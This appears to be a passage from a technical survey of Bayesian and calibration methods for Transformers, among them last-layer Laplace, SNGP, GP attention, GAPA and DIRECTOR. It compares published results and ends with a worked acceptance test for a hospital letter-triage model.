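Both last-layer Laplace and SNGP compute the covariance from weights that training has already chosen. *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, by James Harrison, John Willes and Jasper Snoek (2024), instead learns the mean and covariance by maximizing an ELBO, and does so without random draws. For one example with correct class $y$, let $\mu_k$ and $v_k$ be the mean and variance of logit $k$. The expected fit satisfies

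$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y\mid x)\big]\;\ge\;\mu_y-\log\sum_k e^{\mu_k+v_k/2}.$$

The average of $\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$ on the left side has no exact formula. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, and the average of $e^{z}$ for a Gaussian $z$ is $e^{\mu+v/2}$. Together, these facts give a bound that, minus the usual KL penalty, can be maximized by ordinary gradient descent.

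The bound can be loose. If two logits have means of 4 and 0 and a variance of 1 each, the true expected loss is about 0.04, but the bound gives 0.52. Training on the bound therefore penalizes variance too heavily, which could leave the model overconfident.

A language model's large vocabulary is also a problem for any last-layer method that keeps a separate covariance matrix for each class, because each token is a class. With 100,000 tokens and feature vectors of length 3,072, the full matrices would hold about 944 billion numbers. Keeping only the variances reduces this to about 307 million, the same as the number of weights in the layer.

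### When different inputs have the same features

The main failure of last-layer methods is feature collapse. Suppose each input is a pair of numbers and only the first number separates the classes in the training data. Training pushes the network to use the first number but not to preserve the second. The table gives the variance of a GP at a new input (2, 3) after one observation at the training input (2, 0), with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1.

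| What the features preserve | Distance between feature vectors | Kernel value | Variance at the new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both numbers | 3 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Half the distance | 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| A tenth of the distance | 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| Only the first number | 0 | 1 | 0.09 |

In the last row, the new input has exactly the same variance as the training input. A wider prior, a better optimizer or more draws would not separate them, because the earlier layers have already removed the information that distinguishes them. Last-layer Laplace and variational last layers have the same limitation.

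Liu and colleagues tested this by removing one part of SNGP at a time. Their image model was a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network.

| Test | Ordinary network | Spectral normalization only | GP layer only | SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ECE | 0.085 | 0.098 | 0.064 | 0.025 |
| CIFAR-100, distorted, ECE | 0.239 | 0.272 | 0.166 | 0.117 |
| CIFAR-100 against house numbers, AUPR | 0.882 | 0.879 | 0.876 | 0.923 |
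| Chatbot requests, ECE | 0.024 | 0.037 | 0.075 | 0.014 |
| Chatbot requests, AUPR | 0.757 | 0.733 | 0.831 | 0.880 |

The GP layer alone made BERT's calibration three times worse, and spectral normalization alone never helped, but together they gave the best result in every row. We would expect this if feature collapse were the problem, but the evidence is indirect. The experiment did not measure whether unfamiliar inputs shared features with familiar ones, and spectral normalization could help in other ways, such as by reducing overfitting.

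Plots of the uncertainty in a two-dimensional problem, where the training data formed two crescents, show the failure more directly. The uncertainty of a 12-layer residual network with a GP layer but no spectral normalization still followed the boundary between the classes, so it was low in some places far from any data. SNGP's uncertainty rose away from the crescents, much like that of a GP applied directly to the inputs. When Ye and colleagues repeated the test with a nine-layer Transformer, the class boundary still affected SNGP's uncertainty. This suggests that spectral normalization preserves distances less well in a Transformer, as the missing bound on attention would imply.

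### Gaussian processes on the activations

*Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, 2026) presents Gaussian Process Activations (GAPA), a method that adds variance to a pretrained network's activations without changing its weights or softmax attention. GAPA replaces an activation function such as ReLU with a Gaussian process whose mean is that function.

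To set up GAPA, a developer runs training inputs through the network once and stores the vectors that enter the chosen layer. The GP treats the activation function's outputs at these vectors as its observations. Its prior mean is the activation function itself, so the observations match it exactly, the posterior mean stays the same, and the network's logits do not change. The GP adds only a variance, which grows with distance from the stored vectors. To keep this fast, GAPA compresses the stored vectors into clusters and uses only the 50 nearest cluster centers for each new input. Leaving out the other centers can raise the variance but never lower it.

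GAPA then carries the variances forward with a rule for each kind of layer. A linear layer multiplies them by its squared weights, so inputs with variances of 0.19 and 0.5 and weights of 2 and −1 give an output variance of 4 × 0.19 + 0.5 = 1.26. An activation function multiplies the incoming variance by its squared slope. At an attention layer, if token $t$ gives token $s$ the attention weight $a_{ts}$,

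$$\mathrm{Var}(y_t)=\sum_s a_{ts}^2\,\mathrm{Var}(v_s).$$

This rule treats the attention weights as known and the values as uncertain, the reverse of the attention-level methods. Bergna and colleagues derived a second rule that also makes the attention weights uncertain, but rejected it because it is slower and because the variances grew quickly from layer to layer as uncertainty in the queries, keys and values multiplied. Tracking the correlations between activations could prevent that growth, but would take far too much computation in a large model.

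The rule they kept can instead underestimate the variance, because it assumes that errors in different tokens' values are independent and that averaging cancels them. With equal attention to 100 tokens, each with a variance of 1, the rule gives an output variance of only 0.01. If an unfamiliar text shifts all the values in the same direction, the real variance could stay close to 1.

The meaning of the variance is also questionable. ReLU is a known function, so the GP's variance measures distance from the stored activations rather than uncertainty about ReLU's output. Its scale comes from simple statistics, such as the median distance between training inputs, rather than from how often the model is right, so nothing in the method makes the resulting probabilities calibrated.

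The results fit this reading. On MNIST, GAPA raised a small network's ECE from 0.005 to 0.016, and an appendix table gives 0.049 for what appears to be the same test. But it improved the AUROC for separating digits from pictures of clothing from 0.919 to 0.963. With a 56-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, GAPA's AUROC for detecting pictures of house numbers was 0.953, compared with 0.934 for last-layer Laplace and 0.924 for the original network. Its NLL of 0.230 was better than the original network's 0.252 but worse than last-layer Laplace's 0.213.

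The researchers also applied GAPA to LLaMA-3.2-3B, a language model with about 3 billion parameters, and stored its activations on Wikipedia articles. The task was to separate other Wikipedia text from general web text. With about 1,000 or more cluster centers, GAPA's epistemic uncertainty separated the two better than the entropy of the model's predictions did at any temperature, even one chosen on the test data. Bergna and colleagues concede that the web text was probably familiar to LLaMA. The test therefore shows that GAPA can detect text unlike its stored examples, but not that the model was more likely to be wrong on that text.

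Last-layer Laplace did no better than chance on this task because its curvature estimate was close to zero. The prior then determines the whole covariance, and the variance depends only on the length of the feature vector. LLaMA normalizes that vector before its last layer, so nearly every input would get the same variance.

### Replacing the layers with a random process

*Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) presents DIRECTOR, a method that starts from a trained Transformer but requires further training. It treats the features after each block as steps in a random process, like the steps by which a diffusion model turns noise into a picture. One small network, shared across all steps, learns to predict a Gaussian for the next step's features from the current ones. Its training combines the task loss with a KL term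 that keeps it close to the original model's steps. To make a prediction, DIRECTOR samples the features step by step, so randomness in early steps affects all the later ones.

The small network has 2.7 million parameters for images and 2.59 million for text, compared with 6.24 million and 3.38 million in the original models. The table gives the ECE of the original Transformer and of several corrections. The last column uses a Transformer with KEP-SVGP attention as the starting model.

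| Dataset | Original | Temperature scaling | Last-layer Laplace | DIRECTOR | DIRECTOR from KEP-SVGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.125 | 0.092 | 0.082 | 0.097 | 0.052 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.307 | 0.171 | 0.185 | 0.223 | 0.214 |
| IMDB | 0.070 | 0.029 | 0.058 | 0.054 | 0.032 |
| CoLA | 0.264 | 0.232 | 0.244 | 0.239 | 0.129 |

Applied to an ordinary Transformer, DIRECTOR reduced the ECE on every dataset, but temperature scaling reduced it further each time. DIRECTOR also raised accuracy, from 52.9% to 57.8% on CIFAR-100, which temperature scaling can't do. DIRECTOR's best calibration came from models that already had GP attention, and Dao and colleagues chose different versions of KEP-SVGP for different datasets.

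The last-layer Laplace figure for IMDB is doubtful. The paper gives an NLL of 0.693, which is what a model gets by giving both classes a probability of 0.5. At 85.6% accuracy, such a model would have an ECE of about 0.36, but the paper gives 0.058.

### Random units in the feed-forward layers

*Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling* (Ruffenach, 2026) builds randomness into the feed-forward layers, leaves attention unchanged, and trains the network this way from the start. Each unit uses its input to compute the mean and variance of a Gaussian, draws a value from it, and converts that value into an activation. The training loss includes a KL penalty that keeps each Gaussian near a learned prior, and a control term that prevents units from becoming inactive or unstable.

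The test used a three-layer model trained on about 20,000 examples of writing prompts and stories. The random units lowered perplexity from 119.0 to 105.3 but raised the ECE from 0.035 to 0.051. On a smaller set of 2,000 examples, they improved both. The ordinary model began to overfit after its third pass through the larger set, while the model with random units was still improving at the fifth. The random units may therefore have helped mainly by reducing overfitting.

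In the larger test, the units' Gaussians hardly depended on the input except in the first layer. The KL divergence between the Gaussians and their priors was 0.19 in that layer and about 0.00001 in the other two.

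## Comparing the methods on the same models and choosing between them

Three groups have run several of these methods on the same Transformers. Deep ensembles did best overall in the image tests that included them, while Gaussian process attention sometimes improved calibration but reduced accuracy. Most of the tests used small models trained from scratch, so they only roughly indicate how the methods would perform on a large pretrained model. The choice depends mostly on whether the developer can change the weights and how many passes the system can run.

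### Results on CIFAR-10

Chen and Li compared SGPA, their sparse GP attention, with other methods in 2023. In 2026, Dao et al. and Mahfoozi et al. each reran SGPA in their own comparisons. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE. The networks differ between columns, so only comparisons within a column are fair.

| Method | Chen and Li | Dao and colleagues | Mahfoozi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.1%, 0.208 | 83.8%, 0.125 | 71.5%, 0.065 |
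| Temperature scaling | 78.1%, 0.136 | 83.8%, 0.092 | 71.5%, 0.062 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 79.1%, 0.080 | 84.1%, 0.095 | 71.3%, 0.064 |
| Mean-field VI | 72.0%, 0.033 | – | – |
| Last-layer Laplace | 77.5%, 0.071 | 83.8%, 0.082 | – |
| SNGP | 78.4%, 0.075 | – | 72.7%, 0.063 |
| SGPA | 77.9%, 0.059 | 75.6%, 0.019 | 66.5%, 0.025 |
| RFF-GPA | – | – | 75.9%, 0.046 |
| Deep ensemble | 82.4%, 0.050 | 87.2%, 0.027 | – |
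| Ensemble of SGPA models | 81.7%, 0.018 | – | – |

SGPA kept its accuracy on CIFAR-10 in its designers' own test but lost 5 percentage points in one later comparison and 8 in the other. NLL, which reflects both accuracy and calibration, was also worse for SGPA than for temperature scaling in both later comparisons. Mahfoozi and colleagues measured 0.95 for SGPA and 0.81 for temperature scaling, and Dao and colleagues measured 0.71 and 0.66.

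The number of global keys probably doesn't explain the loss. Mahfoozi and colleagues used 16 per head instead of 32, but Chen and Li found that SGPA was just as accurate with 16. Chen and Li also started SGPA from a network that had already trained for 100 epochs without it, and the later papers don't mention doing this. The loss doesn't always occur. On CIFAR-100, Dao and colleagues found that SGPA matched ordinary training's accuracy of 53% and had an ECE of 0.103, compared with 0.171 for temperature scaling.

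RFF-GPA, the random-feature version, improved both accuracy and calibration on CIFAR-10. If all the calibration error was overconfidence, average confidence was about 78% with ordinary training and 80% with RFF-GPA. The better calibration would then come entirely from higher accuracy, since average confidence did not fall.

Mean-field VI had the lowest ECE of any single model in Chen and Li's test but lost 6 points of accuracy. They dismiss it as underfitting, which is fair on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, however, it had a better NLL than SGPA (2.42 against 2.56) despite its lower accuracy (41% against 53%). The more accurate models were so overconfident that their errors worsened NLL more than their extra correct answers improved it.

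Temperature scaling probably did worse in these tests than it should have. On the IMDB film reviews, Chen and Li report NLL and ECE that are identical to four decimal places with and without it, which is what a temperature of 1 would give. On CIFAR-100 it left an ECE of 0.277, far more than a well-fitted temperature usually leaves on unshifted data. So these results don't show that GP attention beats a properly fitted temperature.

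Data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of its images, helped more than most of the Bayesian methods. In Chen and Li's CIFAR-100 tests, it raised the network's accuracy from 52% to 61% and reduced its ECE from 0.406 to 0.107, lower than the 0.173 of SGPA without augmentation. With augmentation, SGPA and temperature scaling had the same NLL, 1.45, but temperature scaling had a lower ECE, 0.030 against 0.036. The deep ensemble's NLL of 1.30 was still the best among the methods that did not use SGPA.

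### Distorted and unfamiliar images

The table gives accuracy and ECE on CIFAR-10 images with the strongest distortions. Neither group included temperature scaling in this test.

| Method | Chen and Li | Mahfoozi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 48.6%, 0.436 | 50.3%, 0.209 |
| Mean-field VI | 47.8%, 0.168 | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 49.8%, 0.283 | – |
| Last-layer Laplace | 48.3%, 0.267 | – |
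| SNGP | 50.1%, 0.272 | 50.8%, 0.207 |
| SGPA | 48.3%, 0.256 | 44.1%, 0.161 |
| RFF-GPA | – | 51.4%, 0.160 |
| Deep ensemble | 52.5%, 0.217 | – |
| Ensemble of SGPA models | 51.7%, 0.174 | – |

RFF-GPA matched SGPA's calibration here and was 7 points more accurate. It was also less confident than the ordinarily trained model, which was not the case on clean images. But with an ECE of 0.160 at 51% accuracy, its average confidence was probably about 67%, so an operator who relied on that confidence would still accept far too many wrong answers.

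Under strong distortion, mean-field VI was almost as accurate as ordinary training and had the best NLL of any method Chen and Li tested, 1.70, compared with 1.93 for the SGPA ensemble. Its disadvantage on clean images nearly disappeared because the distortions hurt the other models more.

Chen and Li also ranked eight methods on six tests of detecting unfamiliar images. The average AUROC rank, where 1 is best, was 1.3 for the SGPA ensemble, 1.7 for the deep ensemble, 4.3 for last-layer Laplace, 4.5 for SGPA, 6.2 for ordinary training and 7.0 for mean-field VI. The two ensembles did much better than any single model, and a single SGPA model had no advantage over the simpler last-layer method.

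Despite these averages, SGPA was worse than ordinary training at detecting photographs of house numbers when the networks were trained on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.75 for ordinary training. Dao and colleagues found a much larger gap, 0.62 against 0.87. SGPA's variance should rise for inputs far from its global keys, so either these images were not far from the keys inside the network or the extra variance had too little effect on the final probabilities.

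### Text and pretrained models

Last-layer Laplace gave inconsistent results on text. In Chen and Li's tests, it reduced the ECE on CoLA, the grammar task, from 0.264 to 0.024 but raised it on IMDB from 0.052 to 0.191. The width of the Gaussian prior could explain the difference.

Mahfoozi and colleagues compared calibration methods on three text datasets. On newsgroup posts, RFF-GPA had the lowest ECE, 0.130, but temperature scaling had the best NLL, 1.22 against RFF-GPA's 1.32. On a small set of politically biased news articles, RFF-GPA's ECE was 0.123, slightly worse than the 0.120 from ordinary training. They did not test deep ensembles on any dataset, so their results don't show whether RFF-GPA is better than a deep ensemble.

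Neither Chen and Li nor Mahfoozi and colleagues tested a large pretrained model or text generation. RFF-GPA's results come only from the group that designed it, while two other groups have now tested SGPA.

Dao and colleagues tested DIRECTOR, their method of replacing layers with a random process, on two pretrained models. For a Vision Transformer with 86 million parameters, it reduced the ECE from 0.180 to 0.016. But the original model was wrong on only 2.1% of the images, so nearly all of its calibration error must have come from underconfidence, which temperature scaling might also have corrected. On film-review sentiment, DIRECTOR reduced the ECE of Qwen-2.5, a language model with 494 million parameters, only from 0.059 to 0.055.

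### What each method costs

The table compares typical settings from the experiments in this and earlier sections. The computation in ordinary attention grows with the square of the input length.

| Method | Training | Extra storage | Passes per answer | Growth with input length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Seconds, after training | One number | 1 | Quadratic |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One ordinary run | None | 10–30 | Quadratic |
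| Ensemble of five | Five full runs | Four more networks | 5 | Quadratic |
| IVON on all weights | About 20% longer | One more number per weight | Up to 64 | Quadratic |
| BLoB adapter | 8–21% longer than LoRA | 0.02% of a 7B model | 10 | Quadratic |
| Last-layer Laplace | A short fit after training | One covariance | 1 | Quadratic |
| SNGP | One modified run | One covariance per class | 1 | Quadratic |
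| SGPA | One run from scratch | Global keys and covariances | 10 | Quadratic |
| RFF-GPA | One run from scratch | Small | 10 | Linear |

Methods with the same growth rate can differ greatly in running time. A training epoch on CIFAR-10 took Chen and Li 139 seconds with SGPA and 31 seconds without it. On CoLA, which has short sentences and needed only five global keys per head, the times were 20 and 18 seconds. Classifying 200 CIFAR-10 images with ten samples took 0.99 seconds with SGPA, 0.40 with mean-field VI and 0.23 with Monte Carlo dropout.

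In timings by Dao and colleagues, SGPA took 3.4 times as long as an ordinary Vision Transformer to make predictions and used 3.8 times the memory. KEP-SVGP, which handles asymmetric attention, took 15% longer when it replaced one layer. DIRECTOR took 27% longer than the ordinary model but used less memory. Training DIRECTOR took 1.75 hours, on top of the 3.85 hours needed to train the original model.

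RFF-GPA's linear growth matters mainly for long inputs. On a GPU with 24 GB of memory, Mahfoozi and colleagues could run an SGPA layer on at most 1,024 tokens, while an RFF-GPA layer handled 4,096. They used random numbers as input for this test and measured calibration only on inputs of up to 512 tokens. They also describe RFF-GPA as needing a single pass, but they average ten samples per input when testing it.

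### Disagreement can shrink as models grow

A larger model may also give a misleading estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The usual measure is the disagreement between plausible models, and *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) shows that this disagreement can vanish even without additional data.

The argument starts with ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles. Suppose that half of all trained networks give class A a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1. The disagreement between single networks, measured as mutual information, is 0.53 bits. If each member is instead the average of two randomly chosen networks, the disagreement between members falls to 0.27 bits. With 16 networks in each member, it is only 0.03 bits. The disagreement falls even though the overall probability of A stays at 0.5 and the averaging adds no information about the answer.

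The missing disagreement is now inside the members. If $\mathcal{E}$ stands for the choice of member and $\theta$ for the choice of a network within it, then

$$\mathbb{I}[y;\theta\mid x]=\mathbb{I}[y;\mathcal{E}\mid x]+\mathbb{I}[y;\theta\mid\mathcal{E},x].$$

The left side is the disagreement among all the networks. The first term on the right is the disagreement between members, which tends to zero as the members grow. The second term is the disagreement within members, which we cannot measure from each member's averaged output alone.

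Kirsch confirmed this with 24 ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. As the groups grew, mutual information on house-number images collapsed, and its AUROC for detecting them slowly fell.

Kirsch suggests that a wide network may act like an ensemble of smaller ones because its layers average over many units. In simple networks trained on MNIST, greater width reduced mutual information while accuracy stayed about the same. Splitting larger models, including Vision Transformers, into different sub-models recovered some of the lost disagreement. Kirsch acknowledges that these results could have other explanations. A related theory predicts that, under certain conditions, infinitely wide networks all learn the same function regardless of their random starting values.

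The collapse does not necessarily make a model overconfident, because the averaged probability in the example is correct throughout. It also does not always harm detection. On MNIST, wider networks were slightly better at recognizing pictures of clothing as unfamiliar. However, it is risky to treat a low value as evidence that the model has enough data, or to reuse a threshold from a smaller model. An operator who defers cases based on epistemic uncertainty should therefore choose a new threshold for each model.

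### Choosing a method

A developer should start by evaluating the model on held-out data and fitting a temperature. A more complex method is worth using only if it improves on the temperature-scaled model in some way the application needs. For a system that defers to people, that is usually the number of cases it can handle on its own at an acceptable error rate.

If a model is available only through an online service, no one outside the company can put a distribution over its weights or attention. When the service returns token probabilities, the developer can fit a temperature to the probabilities of the allowed answers. Otherwise, the developer can use the model's stated confidence or the agreement between its repeated answers, with a correction fitted on labeled examples. Huang and colleagues found that post-trained models often repeat the same error, so agreement needs careful testing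 on these models.

For a pretrained model whose weights are available, last-layer Laplace is a reasonable next step after temperature scaling because it needs no retraining. SGPA and RFF-GPA are poor choices here because they replace softmax attention.

Bayesian adapters are most useful when fine-tuning on a few hundred or a few thousand examples. Laplace-LoRA suits cases where the adapter is already trained, and BLoB those where it isn't. An ensemble of three adapters is also worth comparing, since it did about as well as BLoB on the largest model tested and needs fewer forward passes.

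For a model trained from scratch, data augmentation and weight decay are the first methods to try because they can improve accuracy as well as calibration. A deep ensemble is the safest next choice if the developer has enough compute for several training runs. IVON needs only one run, but most of its calibration benefit comes from averaging predictions over many forward passes. RFF-GPA is worth testing on long inputs.

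If the data are likely to change, ensembles have performed best, especially with a temperature fitted to each member before averaging. No method here stayed well calibrated under strong distortion, so the developer also needs labeled examples from the new setting. A system that can run only one pass per answer is limited to temperature scaling, last-layer Laplace and SNGP. SNGP requires retraining and did no better than ordinary training on Mahfoozi and colleagues' distorted images.

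### A worked example with an acceptance test

Suppose a hospital group wants a language model with 7 billion parameters to sort referral letters into urgent and routine. An error costs as much as 50 reviews, so the threshold for acting alone is again 0.98. Staff have already sorted 5,500 letters. The developers divide them as follows:

1. They fine-tune the model on 1,000 letters.
2. They fit temperatures on 500.
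3. They choose between methods on 1,000.
4. They keep 2,000 from the same hospitals for the acceptance test.
5. They keep another 1,000 for a separate test at a hospital that supplied no other letters.

Most of the letters go to testing because measuring a low error rate takes many examples. Suppose the candidates produce these results on the 1,000 letters for choosing a method:

| Method | Passes | Letters with confidence of at least 0.98 | Errors among them |
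|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter with temperature scaling | 1 | 430 | 5 |
| Three adapters, each with its own temperature | 3 | 500 | 5 |
| BLoB | 10 | 505 | 5 |

The ensemble would save 70 more reviews per 1,000 letters than the single adapter. BLoB would save only five more than the ensemble, a difference that could easily be chance, and it needs over three times as many passes, so the developers choose the ensemble.

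Before opening the test letters, they set a rule: a system with a true error rate of 2% among the letters it handles alone must have at most a 5% chance of passing. If it handles $n$ letters, the largest permitted number of errors is the largest $k$ that satisfies

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}(0.02)^i(0.98)^{n-i}\le 0.05.$$

For 1,000 letters, the limit $k$ is 12 errors. This is well below 20, the expected number at a 2% error rate, because a system with that rate would often make fewer than 20 errors by chance. A system with a true error rate of 1% would pass about four times in five.

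Suppose the ensemble handles 1,000 of the 2,000 letters from the familiar hospitals without review and makes 9 errors. It passes, but the developers should still look at the letters just above the threshold. If 6 of those errors were among 150 letters with a confidence between 0.98 and 0.99, the error rate in that group would be 4%. Reviewing those letters would then probably cost less than accepting the model's answers. The developers should also separately count urgent letters marked as routine, since those errors could do the most harm.

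Suppose the ensemble handles 500 letters alone at the new hospital and makes 12 errors. The limit for 500 letters is 4, so it fails the acceptance test. The group can use the system at the familiar hospitals while staff at the new one continue to review every letter. Those reviews supply labels for fitting new temperatures, but the developers must repeat the test on letters they did not use for fitting. They should also repeat it whenever they change the model or the prompt.
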